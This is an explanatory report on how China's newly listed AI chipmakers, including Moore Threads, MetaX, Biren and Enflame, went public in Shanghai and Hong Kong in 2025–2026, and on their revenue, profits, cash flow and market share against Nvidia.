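The main obstacle for loss-making chipmakers had been getting approval to list, rather than meeting the written tests. In August 2023 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national market regulator, slowed new listings to support falling share prices, and approval became especially hard for loss-making companies to get. The regulator changed course on 18 June 2025, when its chairman, Wu Qing, announced reforms to the STAR Market.

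The reforms created a "growth tier" for companies that are not yet profitable. Their shares carry a "U" after the name, and small investors must sign an extra risk warning before buying newly listed ones. The CSRC also opened the listing test that has no revenue minimum to AI companies, and let some technology companies ask the exchange to review their documents privately before they apply. The exchange accepted applications from Moore Threads and MetaX on 30 June, twelve days after Wu's announcement.

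### From application to first trade in Shanghai

A company first hires a securities firm as its sponsor, which checks the prospectus and shares legal responsibility for it. Once the exchange accepts the application, it publishes the prospectus and sends the company written questions about its technology, customers and accounts. The answers become public too. A listing committee then votes, and the CSRC decides whether to register the sale. Moore Threads reached the committee vote in 88 days and began trading 158 days after the exchange accepted its application. Enflame took 232 days.

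Institutions such as fund managers and insurers set the price through bids. Each submits a price and the number of shares it would buy. The sponsor discards the highest bids, and the company and sponsor then choose a price, usually near the middle of those that remain. An institution gets no shares if it bids below the final price, and it risks exclusion if it bids far above the others. Even a fund manager who thinks the company is worth much more therefore has reason to guess what the others will bid. Bids for Moore Threads ranged from 88.79 to 159.57 yuan, and the company settled on 114.28.

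Small investors apply at that fixed price through a lottery. To enter, they must already own shares listed in Shanghai, and every 5,000 yuan of holdings lets them apply for one lot of 500 new shares, up to a limit. Because they pay only if they win, most people apply for as many shares as they can. Total applications are therefore a better guide to how many investors expect a quick profit than to how much money they have ready to spend.

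Lock-ups keep many of the shares off the market at first. Strategic investors, who receive a reserved block of shares, and most pre-IPO shareholders must hold their shares for at least a year. A controlling shareholder normally has to wait three years and faces further limits if the company is still making losses. Some institutions also accept a lock-up in return for a larger allotment. At Moore Threads, these institutions agreed to hold 25.8 million shares for nine months, until September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock* (2026).

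The STAR Market does not limit price movements during a share's first five trading days. After that, the price can rise or fall at most 20% a day.

### Hong Kong's Chapter 18C

The Hong Kong exchange introduced Chapter 18C in March 2023 for technology companies that could not meet its ordinary financial tests. A "commercial" company, with revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest financial year, originally needed an expected market value of at least HK$6 billion. A "pre-commercial" company, with less revenue, needed at least HK$10 billion. In August 2024 the exchange and the city's securities regulator announced that these minimums would fall to HK$4 billion and HK$8 billion until August 2027.

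Biren and Iluvatar CoreX had enough revenue to count as commercial. Denglin listed as a pre-commercial company, so its share name carries a "P" as a warning. 金融界's *登临科技过聆讯，专注于GPU领域，估值约72亿元* (2026) gives lower market-value limits for pre-commercial companies, HK$8 billion reduced to HK$6 billion. The difference didn't affect Denglin, which was worth about HK$14.1 billion at its offer price, by 杨's figures.

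A commercial company must devote at least 15% of its operating spending to research. A pre-commercial company must devote at least 30%, or 50% if its revenue is below HK$150 million. Applicants also need substantial backing from experienced, independent investors, at least two of whom must have invested a year or more before the application. The exchange relies partly on these investors' judgement because it has no record of profits to use in valuing the business.

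Founders and senior managers cannot sell their shares for one year after listing if the company is commercial, or two years if it is pre-commercial. The main early investors must wait half as long in each case.

Few companies listed under Chapter 18C at first, but AI companies have since made it popular. Six companies listed under it in the first three months of 2026, compared with five in all of 2025 (Ng, 2026, *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules*).

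### From filing to first trade in Hong Kong

Since May 2025, specialist technology companies have been able to apply confidentially to list in Hong Kong. The exchange and the Securities and Futures Commission, the city's market regulator, question the company in private, so competitors have less time to study its plans and a company that withdraws avoids publicity. A mainland company must also file its listing plans with the CSRC in Beijing.

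The exchange's listing committee then holds a hearing to decide whether the company is suitable to list. If the committee has no major objections, the company publishes a nearly complete prospectus and its banks start looking for buyers. Denglin passed its hearing on 25 October 2026, as 金融界 reported, and began trading sixteen days later.

Some large buyers, called cornerstone investors, commit to buying shares before the general sale opens. They are promised a fixed amount of stock at the offer price, and in return they agree to be named in the prospectus and to hold their shares for six months. Biren had 23 cornerstone investors, which together agreed to buy US$372.5 million of shares, about half the sale. A well-known cornerstone investor can reassure other investors, although one that also does business with the company may have other reasons to buy.

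The company offers most of the remaining shares to institutions and a small part to the public. Under Chapter 18C, the public part starts at 5% or more of the sale and rises to 20% if people apply for at least 50 times the shares reserved for them. If there are not enough shares, the company holds a ballot. Hong Kong brokers often lend small investors most of the money for an application, so very high demand figures there also overstate how much people are willing to invest.

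### The sales

The table gives the closing price on the first day of trading, not that day's high. The money raised is the total before fees and other costs.

| Company | First day of trading | Offer price | Money raised | First-day close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | 114.28 yuan | 8.00bn yuan | 600.50 yuan | +425% |
| MetaX | Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | 104.66 yuan | 4.20bn yuan | 829.90 yuan | +693% |
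| Biren | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | HK$19.60 | HK$5.58bn | HK$34.46 | +76% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | HK$144.60 | HK$3.68bn | HK$156.80 | +8% |
| Enflame | Shanghai, 11 September 2026 | 142.18 yuan | 6.12bn yuan | 397.00 yuan | +179% |
| Denglin | Hong Kong, 10 November 2026 | HK$231.00 | HK$1.41bn | HK$213.00 | −8% |

Of Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, only Biren listed in January 2026, though some accounts say all three did. The three listings fell within four weeks of one another (苗, 2026, *科创板上市八个月后 摩尔线程筹划赴香港IPO*). The confusion may come from Iluvatar CoreX, which also listed in January, or from Enflame, whose application the Shanghai exchange accepted on 22 January.

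Moore Threads sold 70 million shares. It planned in its prospectus to spend about 2.5 billion yuan on a new AI chip for training and inference, the same amount on a new graphics chip, and about 2 billion on a processor that combines AI and other functions on one chip. The remaining 1 billion was for general running costs. A week after listing, the company announced that it might put up to 7.5 billion yuan of the proceeds in low-risk financial products until it needed the money. Chinese companies often do this with IPO money, but the sum was nearly everything Moore Threads had received after costs, and investors who had expected it to spend urgently on chips criticized the announcement.

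MetaX sold 40.1 million shares, about a tenth of the company. Roughly one in 3,000 application lots won in its share lottery. MetaX planned to spend about 2.5 billion yuan on developing and producing new general-purpose GPUs, 450 million on an inference GPU and 1 billion on research for newer uses. Its shares rose more on their first day than those of Moore Threads, whose debut less than two weeks earlier had brought large gains to small investors with winning lots.

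Biren priced its Hong Kong shares at the top of the advertised range. Small investors applied for about 2,348 times the shares initially set aside for them. The stock more than doubled to HK$42.88 on its first day of trading but lost much of that gain before the close. Biren planned to spend about 85% of the money it raised on research and development and the rest on sales and running costs.

Iluvatar CoreX followed six days later. Investors applied for about 414 times the shares available in its public offer. The shares opened more than 30% higher but closed up only 8%. The company planned to spend about 80% of the proceeds on its chips and software and the rest on marketing and running costs.

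### How a small sale produces a large rise

Moore Threads shows how the Shanghai system can multiply a share price in a day. The company had about 470 million shares after the IPO. It had sold 70 million of them, but strategic investors held 14 million under a one-year lock-up and institutions had agreed to keep 25.8 million for nine months:

70 million − 14 million − 25.8 million ≈ 30 million shares

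Only about 6% of the company was therefore available to trade on the first day.

More than 99% of the accounts that entered the lottery got no shares. About 4.83 million accounts applied for 46.2 billion shares, and the company had 16.8 million for them, or one for every 2,750 requested. The shares came in lots of 500, so at most 33,600 accounts could win any.

If one in ten of the unsuccessful applicants had still wanted the stock and placed the STAR Market's minimum order of 200 shares, they would have been trying to buy about 96 million shares, three times the number available even if every holder had been willing to sell. The price would then have had to rise until enough buyers gave up and enough holders sold. A successful applicant who paid 57,140 yuan for one lot had shares worth 300,250 yuan by the close, a gain of about 243,000 yuan.

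At the closing price of 600.50 yuan, all 470 million shares were worth 282 billion yuan, although most could not trade. On paper, the buyers of the 70 million new shares had gained about 34 billion yuan and the earlier shareholders about 194 billion. Moore Threads itself received only the 8 billion yuan from selling the new shares at 114.28 yuan each, or about 7.6 billion after costs.

At the closing price, the same 70 million shares would have brought in 42 billion yuan. Moore Threads could not necessarily have raised that much. The price was high partly because few shares were on the market, and many people who applied at 114.28 yuan would not have done so at 600. But a company whose shares rise fivefold in a day has probably sold them too cheaply, leaving its earlier owners with a smaller part of the business than they could have kept while raising the same money.

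Selling only a small part of the company isn't enough by itself to make the price rise on the first day. Denglin also sold about a tenth of its stock, and its price fell. Among the three Hong Kong IPOs, first-day results followed public demand. Biren had by far the most applications per share and rose the most, Iluvatar CoreX came next, and Denglin had the fewest. Three sales are too few to establish a rule, but the order fits the idea that first-day buying comes from applicants who didn't get all the shares they wanted.

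### Enflame, September 2026

Enflame was the last of the "four little dragons" to list. The CSRC approved its share sale in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Enflame wins IPO approval* (2026), and investors could apply for shares on 2 September. Chi (2026) reported in *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies as Enflame Technology lists* that the company sold 43.04 million shares and raised 6.119 billion yuan, slightly more than its 6 billion target. The shares sold made up 10% of the company, which was worth 61.19 billion yuan at the offer price.

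Enflame's shares rose as much as 234% on their first day of trading and closed 179% higher. Moore Threads and MetaX had gained more on their first days, but they started from lower valuations than Enflame, at about 54 billion and 42 billion yuan based on their offer prices.

Enflame's market value rose by almost 110 billion yuan on the first day of trading, about 18 times what the company raised. About nine-tenths of that paper gain went to pre-IPO shareholders. The largest outside beneficiary was Tencent, which together with its affiliates held 20.3% of Enflame, China Economic Review reported when the sale won approval.

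Enflame will use the money from its IPO mainly to develop and produce its fifth and sixth generations of AI chips, and also for hardware and software that work closely together. By September it had launched five chips across four generations of its architecture.

### Denglin, November 2026

Denglin sold 6.125 million shares at HK$231, the bottom of its price range. It raised HK$1.41 billion, or HK$1.31 billion after costs, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU maker Denglin Technology raises HK$1.41 billion in Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

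Demand for Denglin Technology's shares was weak from the start. 东方财富网's *新股定价丨登临科技今日上市，获逾2倍认购，每股定价231港元，一手中签率100%* (2026) reported about 3,800 public applications, for a total of 2.11 times the shares on offer to the public. Everyone who applied for the minimum of 25 shares got them. Institutions applied for only 1.34 times the shares set aside for them. This left few disappointed applicants to buy on the first day, when the shares, priced at HK$231 in the offering, opened at HK$229, fell to HK$211 and closed at HK$213.

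The rest of the market doesn't fully explain this. A chip-packaging company that debuted the same day closed 28% above its offer price, according to Now財經's *【新股表現】登臨收市低招股價逾7% 芯德半導體高招股價28%* (2026). Cheng's *Deal Analysis* (2026) reported that Lightelligence, a Shanghai company that develops chips using light, had priced its Hong Kong IPO at the top of its range in April. Investors were still buying shares in chip companies but showed less interest in Denglin. It is much smaller than Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren or Enflame, and by November buyers could choose among five recently listed AI chipmakers.

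Denglin's cornerstone investors had close ties to it. An investment platform of Tongfu Microelectronics, which packages Denglin's chips, agreed to buy 200 million yuan of shares, about a sixth of the sale. Oriza Holdings is owned by the city of Suzhou, where Denglin moved its headquarters from Shanghai in 2024. Oriza had invested in earlier rounds and bought more as a cornerstone investor. Both buyers had reasons to buy besides the expected return, so their orders are weaker evidence of Denglin's market value than orders from unconnected funds would be. At the close of the first day of trading, Tongfu's new holding was worth about 16 million yuan less than it had cost.

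Denglin plans to spend 35% of the net proceeds on improving its current GPUs, 25% on new products, 20% on software tools and the rest on marketing and running costs.

Denglin could have raised slightly more. Its banks had allotted about 610,000 shares beyond the original offer and had an option to buy that number from the company at the offer price. This is a common way to steady a new stock. If the price rises, the banks use the option and the company receives extra money. If it falls, they can buy the shares for less on the market, which also supports the price. Denglin announced on 6 December that the option had expired unused the day before, so it issued no additional shares.

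### Biren's second sale

In July 2026, six months after its IPO, Biren announced that it would sell 153 million new shares at HK$46.20 each to raise about HK$7 billion (US$892.5 million). The price was 9.9% below the last close (Cao, 2026, *China’s Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia*). Biren planned to spend 60% of the money on producing and selling its next generation of GPUs, and told investors that it needed the capital to fill orders on time.

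Biren's IPO had raised HK$5.58 billion from about 285 million shares. The July sale was to raise about a quarter more money from little over half as many shares, so existing owners would give up a smaller part of the company for each dollar raised than in the IPO. That benefit depends on the share price staying high until the company sells the shares.

Such sales can be fast in Hong Kong, where shareholders can give a listed company's board advance permission to issue a limited number of shares, and its banks can then find buyers overnight. In Shanghai, a company normally needs another review for each new issue. It must also generally wait 18 months after its last share sale, or six if it has spent most of the money it raised.

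### The Hong Kong plans of MetaX and Moore Threads

These differences give companies listed in Shanghai a reason to issue H shares as well. MetaX announced its plan to do so on 12 June 2026, less than six months after its first listing. The new shares would make up at most 5% of the enlarged company, according to Chen (2026) in *China’s Nvidia challenger MetaX eyes Hong Kong share sale*. About 400 million shares already exist, so the limit is roughly 21 million new ones. The banks could also have an option on up to 15% more, 杨 (2026) reported in *国产 GPU 厂商沐曦股份筹划赴港上市*.

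MetaX wants the money for new GPUs, its MXMACA software platform, investments in suppliers, possible acquisitions, marketing and running costs. In papers for a meeting on 29 June, it told shareholders that the plan needed two-thirds of the votes and clearance from the CSRC and from Hong Kong's exchange and regulator (沐曦股份, 2026). The confidential filing reported in July suggests that shareholders approved the plan. In early December, MetaX had a few weeks left to meet its reported year-end target.

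Moore Threads is at an earlier stage. Its board approved an H-share plan in August, and the company would have 24 months from shareholder approval to carry it out, as 苗 reported. The company said it wants the listing so it can expand internationally and recruit foreign researchers and managers. It had not decided how many shares to sell or when, and it warned of major uncertainty over whether the sale would go ahead, according to 钛媒体's *摩尔线程：筹划发行H股股票并在港交所主板上市*. The sale would raise money in a currency that is easier to spend abroad than yuan, but Moore Threads is on the US Entity List, which limits what it can buy there.

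## How fast are the companies growing, and do they make money?

The newly listed AI chipmakers are growing very quickly from a small base, but most still lose money on their main business. Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame each sold more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Biren did so in six months. Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX reported net profits for their latest periods. Without investment gains and other income from outside the chip business, Moore Threads and Iluvatar CoreX would have lost money, and MetaX would have earned about 40% as much. Biren and Enflame still report losses. Denglin is much smaller than the other five, with annual revenue below HK$250 million when it listed.

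### Did Moore Threads triple its revenue in 2025?

Moore Threads' revenue rose 243% in 2025, from 438 million yuan to 1.505 billion. That is about 3.4 times the 2024 figure, slightly more than the tripling Deng reported in *Moore Threads shares soar as much as 12% after US$4.3m profit*.

It also lost about 1 billion yuan. Deng gives the loss as 1.02 billion, a preliminary figure that Moore Threads published in February before its auditors had checked it. TrendForce's *Moore Threads Reportedly Turns Profitable in 1Q26 but Remains Loss-Making in 2025* gives 1.001 billion, which comes from the audited annual report in April. Companies often make small corrections like this between preliminary and audited results.

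Moore Threads pays its staff partly in shares, which dilutes existing shareholders' stakes but uses no cash. Without that expense, its 2025 loss would have been 648 million yuan. The main cause of the loss was research, which cost 1.305 billion yuan, or 87% of revenue. Gross profit (revenue minus the cost of goods sold) was only 987 million yuan, so the company would have lost money even if it had spent nothing on sales and administration.

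### Moore Threads' revenue by quarter

Moore Threads' revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan, up 147.42% from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*. Dividing 1,736 by 2.4742 gives about 702 million yuan for the first half of 2025. The company's filings compare each period's revenue with the same period a year earlier, so the same method works for other periods, and subtracting one period's revenue from another's gives the figure for each quarter.

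| Quarter | Revenue (million yuan) | Change from previous quarter | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 289 | – | – |
| April–June 2025 | 413 | +43% | – |
| July–September 2025 | 83 | −80% | – |
| October–December 2025 | 721 | +770% | – |
| January–March 2026 | 738 | +2% | +155% |
| April–June 2026 | 999 | +35% | +142% |
| July–September 2026 | 1,552 | +55% | +1,774% |

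每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程：第三季度净利润为4926.04万元 同比环比均扭亏为盈* (2026) reported that Moore Threads attributed its growth in the third quarter of 2026 to strong demand from the AI industry. Demand may well explain why revenue rose 55% in three months. The 1,774% increase over a year is due much more to the third quarter of 2025, when revenue fell to 83 million yuan. If revenue in that quarter had been 567 million yuan, midway between the quarters before and after it, the annual increase would have been 174%, which is still very fast but close to the growth in the previous two quarters.

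The weak quarter also inflates the nine-month growth rate of 319%. Replacing 83 million with 567 million would reduce it to about 159%.

Quarterly revenue can vary this much because a few large orders make up much of the business. In March 2026 Moore Threads won an order worth 660 million yuan for one of its KUAE computing clusters, almost as much as its total revenue that quarter. Delivering an order of that size a few weeks early or late can greatly change the results of two quarters. The company's revenue over the latest four quarters, a steadier measure, was 4.01 billion yuan, nearly 2.7 times its revenue in 2025.

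### How can the same nine months show a profit and a loss?

For January to September 2026, Moore Threads reported a net profit of 38 million yuan, but a loss of 131 million yuan excluding non-recurring items. Chinese companies publish the second figure to show their results without government subsidies, most investment gains and other income that may not recur. Those items added about 169 million yuan after tax.

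Moore Threads had operating costs of 3.369 billion yuan, slightly more than its revenue of 3.289 billion, according to 卜 in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*. Other income, investment returns and changes in the value of financial assets helped it make a profit. Some of this money probably came from IPO proceeds that the company had planned to put into low-risk financial products.

The quarterly figures are more encouraging. Excluding non-recurring items, Moore Threads lost 54 million yuan in the first quarter and about 97 million in the second, then made a profit of 20 million in the third, while it increased research spending by 88% from a year earlier, to 571 million yuan. The company expenses essentially all its research immediately, although accounting rules let companies spread some development costs over later years. It had told investors in its prospectus to expect a profit in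 2027 at the earliest, so it is ahead of plan.

But the 20 million yuan profit was only 1.3% of the quarter's revenue. Moore Threads held 3.36 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September, and a 0.6% write-down would have erased the profit. The company can cover its costs at this level of sales, but one quarter is not enough to show that it will do so regularly.

### Where did the cash go?

Moore Threads reported a small profit for the nine months, but its operations used 3.31 billion yuan of cash. A company pays for parts when it buys them but doesn't count their cost against profit until it sells the finished product. It can also record a sale before the customer pays.

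Three changes on the balance sheet account for all of the outflow. Inventories rose by 2.03 billion yuan, according to Moore Threads' third-quarter report. Advance payments to suppliers rose by about 800 million yuan and unpaid customer bills by about 560 million, based on figures in 第一财经's *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (2026). Without these increases, which total about 3.4 billion yuan, the business would have taken in slightly more cash than it spent.

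The cost of goods sold was about 775 million yuan in the third quarter, so the inventories would last 13 months at the same rate of sales. If sales grew by half every quarter, they would last little more than six months. The inventories also equal more than nine months of revenue, but cost of goods sold is a better comparison because companies value inventories at cost. Moore Threads says it is expanding production and building up strategic stock, which is sensible for a growing company when parts are scarce.

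Inventory is risky because AI chips lose value quickly. A better chip from a competitor, or a decision by Beijing to let in more Nvidia processors, could force Moore Threads to cut its prices and write down its inventory. Unused parts might keep their value better than finished chips, especially memory that other manufacturers also need. The company also faces the risk that suppliers may be late in delivering goods it has paid for in advance.

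Moore Threads had 5.39 billion yuan of cash at the end of September, 41% less than at the start of the year. That would last about 15 more months at the same rate of outflow, not counting any money in longer-term financial products. The company could stop building up inventory, so it is not in immediate danger of running out of cash. But its cash limits how long it can keep expanding this way without borrowing or selling more shares.

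### The fall in gross margin

Moore Threads' gross margin, which is gross profit as a share of revenue, fell from about 62% in the first nine months of 2025 to 54% in the same period of 2026. These figures understate the decline because the company made almost no gross profit on its small sales in the third quarter of 2025. Its margin was about 69% in the first half of 2025, 57% in the first half of 2026 and about 50% in the third quarter of 2026.

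A lower margin can be a normal result of growth. Large customers expect discounts, and a company may sell complete clusters that include servers and other equipment on which it earns little. Moore Threads' total gross profit rose 264% in the nine months, to 1.77 billion yuan, giving it much more money for research. It would be more worrying if the company were paying more for parts or cutting prices to compete. 卜 pointed out that it doesn't publish quarterly margins for each product, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. Enflame has also reported a lower margin and blamed rising material prices, which suggests that costs are at least part of the problem.

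A simple calculation shows why the margin matters so much to a company with large research costs:

revenue needed to cover research = research spending ÷ gross margin

Moore Threads spends 571 million yuan a quarter on research. To cover that from gross profit, it needs revenue of about 920 million yuan at a gross margin of 62%, or 1.14 billion at 50%. Its third-quarter revenue exceeded the higher figure, leaving some money for sales and administration. If the margin keeps falling while research spending rises, the company will have to grow quickly to avoid losing money again.

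### The accounts side by side

Amounts in the table are in millions of yuan. The percentages after revenue are increases over the same period a year earlier. Net results are those attributable to shareholders where the company reports them separately.

| Company and period | Revenue | Net result | Research spending | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads, 2025 | 1,505 (+243%) | −1,001 | 1,305 | 66% |
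| Moore Threads, January–September 2026 | 3,289 (+319%) | +38 | 1,340 | 54% |
| MetaX, 2025 | about 1,640 (+121%) | −830 excluding non-recurring items | – | – |
| MetaX, January–September 2026 | 2,824 (+128%) | +639 | – | – |
| Biren, 2025 | 1,035 (+207%) | −1,042 (operating loss) | 572 in the first half | 54% |
| Biren, January–June 2026 | 1,236 (+1,998%) | −377 | 804 | 43% |
| Iluvatar CoreX, 2025 | 1,034 (+92%) | −1,004 | 451 in the first half | 54% |
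| Iluvatar CoreX, January–June 2026 | 946 (+192%) | +106 | 559 | 17% |
| Enflame, 2025 | about 1,100 | – | – | – |
| Enflame, January–September 2026 | 2,332 (+332%) | −754 | – | 32% |

The net results are not fully comparable. Shanghai-listed companies report profit excluding non-recurring items, while Hong Kong-listed companies choose their own "adjusted" measures, which usually leave out share-based pay and some IPO-related costs.

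### MetaX

MetaX has the strongest recent results of the five. Excluding non-recurring items, it made a profit of 259 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. 第一财经's *沐曦股份：前三季度营收28.24亿元，同比增长128.45%* (2026) reports that the third quarter was the company's second profitable quarter in a row by that measure. Revenue in the third quarter was 1.5 billion yuan, more than in the first half of the year.

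The reported net profit was much larger, at 639 million yuan. According to 凤凰网's *沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026), 59.4% of it came from non-recurring items, mainly gains on financial assets. In a forecast reported in 每日经济新闻's *沐曦股份：预计2026年前三季度净利润5.87亿元至7.17亿元，同比扭亏为盈* (2026), MetaX attributed the profit partly to its investments in companies along its supply chain. Such gains can reverse quickly. MetaX gained 926 million yuan on financial assets in the first half but lost 383 million in the third quarter. As a result, its third-quarter net profit of 27 million yuan understated how well the chip business did, since MetaX made 308 million excluding non-recurring items.

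MetaX's cash flow is less reassuring. Its operations used 1.34 billion yuan more than they brought in over the nine months, although only 41 million of that was in the third quarter. It received 2.67 billion yuan from customers but paid suppliers 2.59 billion and staff 840 million. Advance payments to suppliers reached 2.31 billion yuan, equal to 82% of nine-month revenue, and customers owed it another 1.42 billion. MetaX did not explain in its quarterly report which suppliers it had paid or for what.

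Sales volume may also be growing faster than revenue per chip. MetaX sold 33,600 C-series GPUs in 2025, 147% more than the year before, while its total revenue rose 121%, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Doubles Revenue Amid Push for Domestic Chips* (2026). The company may have cut prices or sold more of its cheaper models, but slower sales of other products could also explain the gap.

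Some of MetaX's staff share awards depend on the company reaching 6 billion yuan in revenue in 2027. 凤凰网's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026) compared this target with the roughly 3.77 billion yuan of revenue MetaX would have in 2026 at its average pace for the first nine months, which makes the target look ambitious. At its third-quarter pace, though, MetaX's annual revenue would already be 6 billion yuan.

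### Biren

Biren's growth rate, like that of Moore Threads, is high partly because it is measured from a low starting point. Its revenue was 1.236 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up from 59 million a year earlier, according to Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. But Biren had made most of its 2025 deliveries late in the year. Bamboo Works put revenue in the second half of 2025 at about 976 million yuan, so revenue grew about 27% from that half to the next. 杨 (2026) reported in *壁仞科技：上半年营收暴涨2107%* that Biren itself gave the low starting point as one reason for the large percentage increase.

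Biren's loss fell from 1.6 billion yuan to 377 million, partly because of an accounting change. Before its IPO, Biren recorded early investors' right to get their money back as a debt. Such a debt can grow as the company becomes more valuable, and the increase counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The right ended with the IPO. Biren's adjusted loss fell by 39%, from 552 million yuan to 337 million.

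Biren also said that a better mix of products had raised its gross margin. The margin was 43% in the first half of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier but down from the second half of 2025. Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a full-year gross profit of 557 million yuan, which implies a margin of about 55% in that half. At 43%, Biren would have needed nearly 1.9 billion yuan of revenue to cover its research in the first half of 2026, about 50% more than it had.

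### Iluvatar CoreX

Iluvatar CoreX's first-half profit came from investing in another company's IPO. In April 2026 it invested 100 million yuan in the Shanghai listing of SJ Semiconductor, a chip-packaging and testing company. By the end of June the shares were worth 856 million yuan. Iluvatar CoreX counted the 756 million yuan gain as income, although it had agreed not to sell the shares for a year.

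The company acknowledged that its profit came mainly from gains on financial assets, according to 华尔街见闻's *天数智芯：预计2026年上半年扭亏为盈，净利润约6000万元至1.4亿元*. Without those gains, it would have lost about 654 million yuan, more than the 609 million it lost a year earlier, even though revenue almost tripled.

Iluvatar CoreX's gross margin fell from 50% to 17%. More than half of that drop came from reselling semiconductor components. 金融界 reported that the company sold them for 14.8 million yuan and made a gross loss of 171 million. The company said that this was not a main business and that it had made the sales to meet customers' purchasing needs and maintain important relationships. If it does not repeat them, the margin should recover.

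The margin on Iluvatar CoreX's own GPUs fell less, from 50% to 44%. Sales shifted towards its ZK inference chips, whose revenue grew more than sevenfold and made up about 70% of the company's GPU sales. Inference may be an easier market to enter than training, but the ZK chips had a margin of 36%, compared with 65% for the TG training chips.

The company's operations used 2.79 billion yuan of cash in six months, almost three times its revenue. Inventories rose from 710 million to 1.97 billion yuan, and bank loans rose from about 1 billion to 2.69 billion. In July the company sold new shares for HK$7.07 billion, nearly twice what it had raised in its IPO six months earlier. It planned to spend 60% of the net proceeds on buying and storing materials and parts.

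### Enflame

Enflame's losses are shrinking as its revenue grows. It lost about 632 million yuan on revenue of 1.12 billion in the first half of 2026, then 122 million on revenue of 1.21 billion in the third quarter. Non-recurring items, such as investment gains, reduced the nine-month loss only slightly, from 762 million yuan to 754 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *燧原科技：第三季度净利润亏损1.22亿元*.

Enflame expects to make a profit in 2027 unless something outside its control seriously disrupts the business, according to 金融界's *燧原科技：若经营不受不可抗力重大影响，预计2027年合并报表盈利* (2026). Its chairman, Zhao Lidong, hopes to raise its 32% gross margin by improving manufacturing yields, securing long-term supply agreements and selling more high-value products. At that margin, Enflame keeps much less of each sale to pay for research than Moore Threads does.

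Enflame's finance chief, Tang Wei, told investors that the company also pays suppliers early and collects from customers late. Even so, its contract liabilities, mostly customer prepayments, were more than 18 times their level at the end of 2025. Prepayments are better evidence of demand than a large stock of chips because the customers have already committed money. Enflame had 7.43 billion yuan of cash at the end of September, more than its IPO had raised that month.

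### Cambricon and Nvidia

Cambricon shows that an independent Chinese AI chip designer can make substantial profits. In 2025 it made its first annual profit, 2.06 billion yuan on revenue of 6.5 billion. The other five companies had combined revenue of about 6.3 billion that year. In the first nine months of 2026, Cambricon's revenue rose 107% to 9.53 billion yuan and its net profit was 3.72 billion.

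The difference is mainly one of scale. Cambricon's gross margin was about 55% in the first half of 2026, slightly below that of Moore Threads. It spent 702 million yuan on research, less than either Moore Threads or Biren, according to TrendForce's *China's AI Chip Makers Make Waves*. That was only 12% of its revenue, compared with 44% at Moore Threads and 65% at Biren. Cambricon's own share was 91% in 2024. It fell to 18% in 2025 because sales grew more than fivefold while research costs rose only 9%, Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* reported.

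Cambricon is also building up inventory, which more than doubled in nine months to 11.67 billion yuan. As at Moore Threads, that was more than its revenue over the period. Its operations used 84 million yuan of cash in the third quarter despite a net profit of 1.4 billion yuan. So large inventories alone don't mean a chipmaker can't sell its products, though Cambricon's profits give it more room to absorb a fall in the value of its inventory.

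Even Cambricon is tiny compared with Nvidia, which made a profit of nearly US$60 billion in a single quarter, according to an August 2026 headline in 金融界. Moore Threads' revenue over the twelve months to September was about US$590 million, less than Nvidia's average daily profit that quarter.

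## Who buys the chips, and would they rather have Nvidia's?

State-backed computing centres, telecom operators, internet companies and AI developers buy most of China's AI chips. Many private buyers would still choose Nvidia for training large models if they could get its better products. They have more reason to choose domestic chips for inference, and ByteDance began using Cambricon's chips for this while it could still buy from Nvidia. Nvidia remained the largest supplier in the first half of 2026, with 34% of the AI chips shipped in China, followed by Huawei with 28%. The newly listed companies are much smaller, and some have depended on a handful of customers for most of their revenue.

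### Shipments by supplier

The market researcher IDC estimates how many AI accelerator cards each supplier ships in China. Reuters obtained IDC's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The 2025 figures appear in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), and the 2026 figures appear in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). In the table, "about" marks numbers calculated from IDC's rounded percentages.

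| Supplier | Cards, 2025 | Share | Cards, January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
| All others | about 420,000 | 10% | about 380,000 | 19% |

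The last row for 2025 includes 160,000 cards from AMD, about 66,000 from MetaX and about 50,000 from Iluvatar CoreX. That leaves roughly 140,000 for Moore Threads, Enflame, Biren, Denglin and any other Chinese supplier. So the six newly listed companies together shipped at most about 260,000 cards in 2025, or one in fifteen.

Nvidia's shipments have fallen steadily. IDC reported a 44% year-on-year drop for the first half of 2026, which implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million cards in the first half of 2025 and about 990,000 in the second. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 cards in the first half of 2025, about 500,000 in the second, and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The latest figure was a large increase from a year earlier but a fairly small one from the previous six months.

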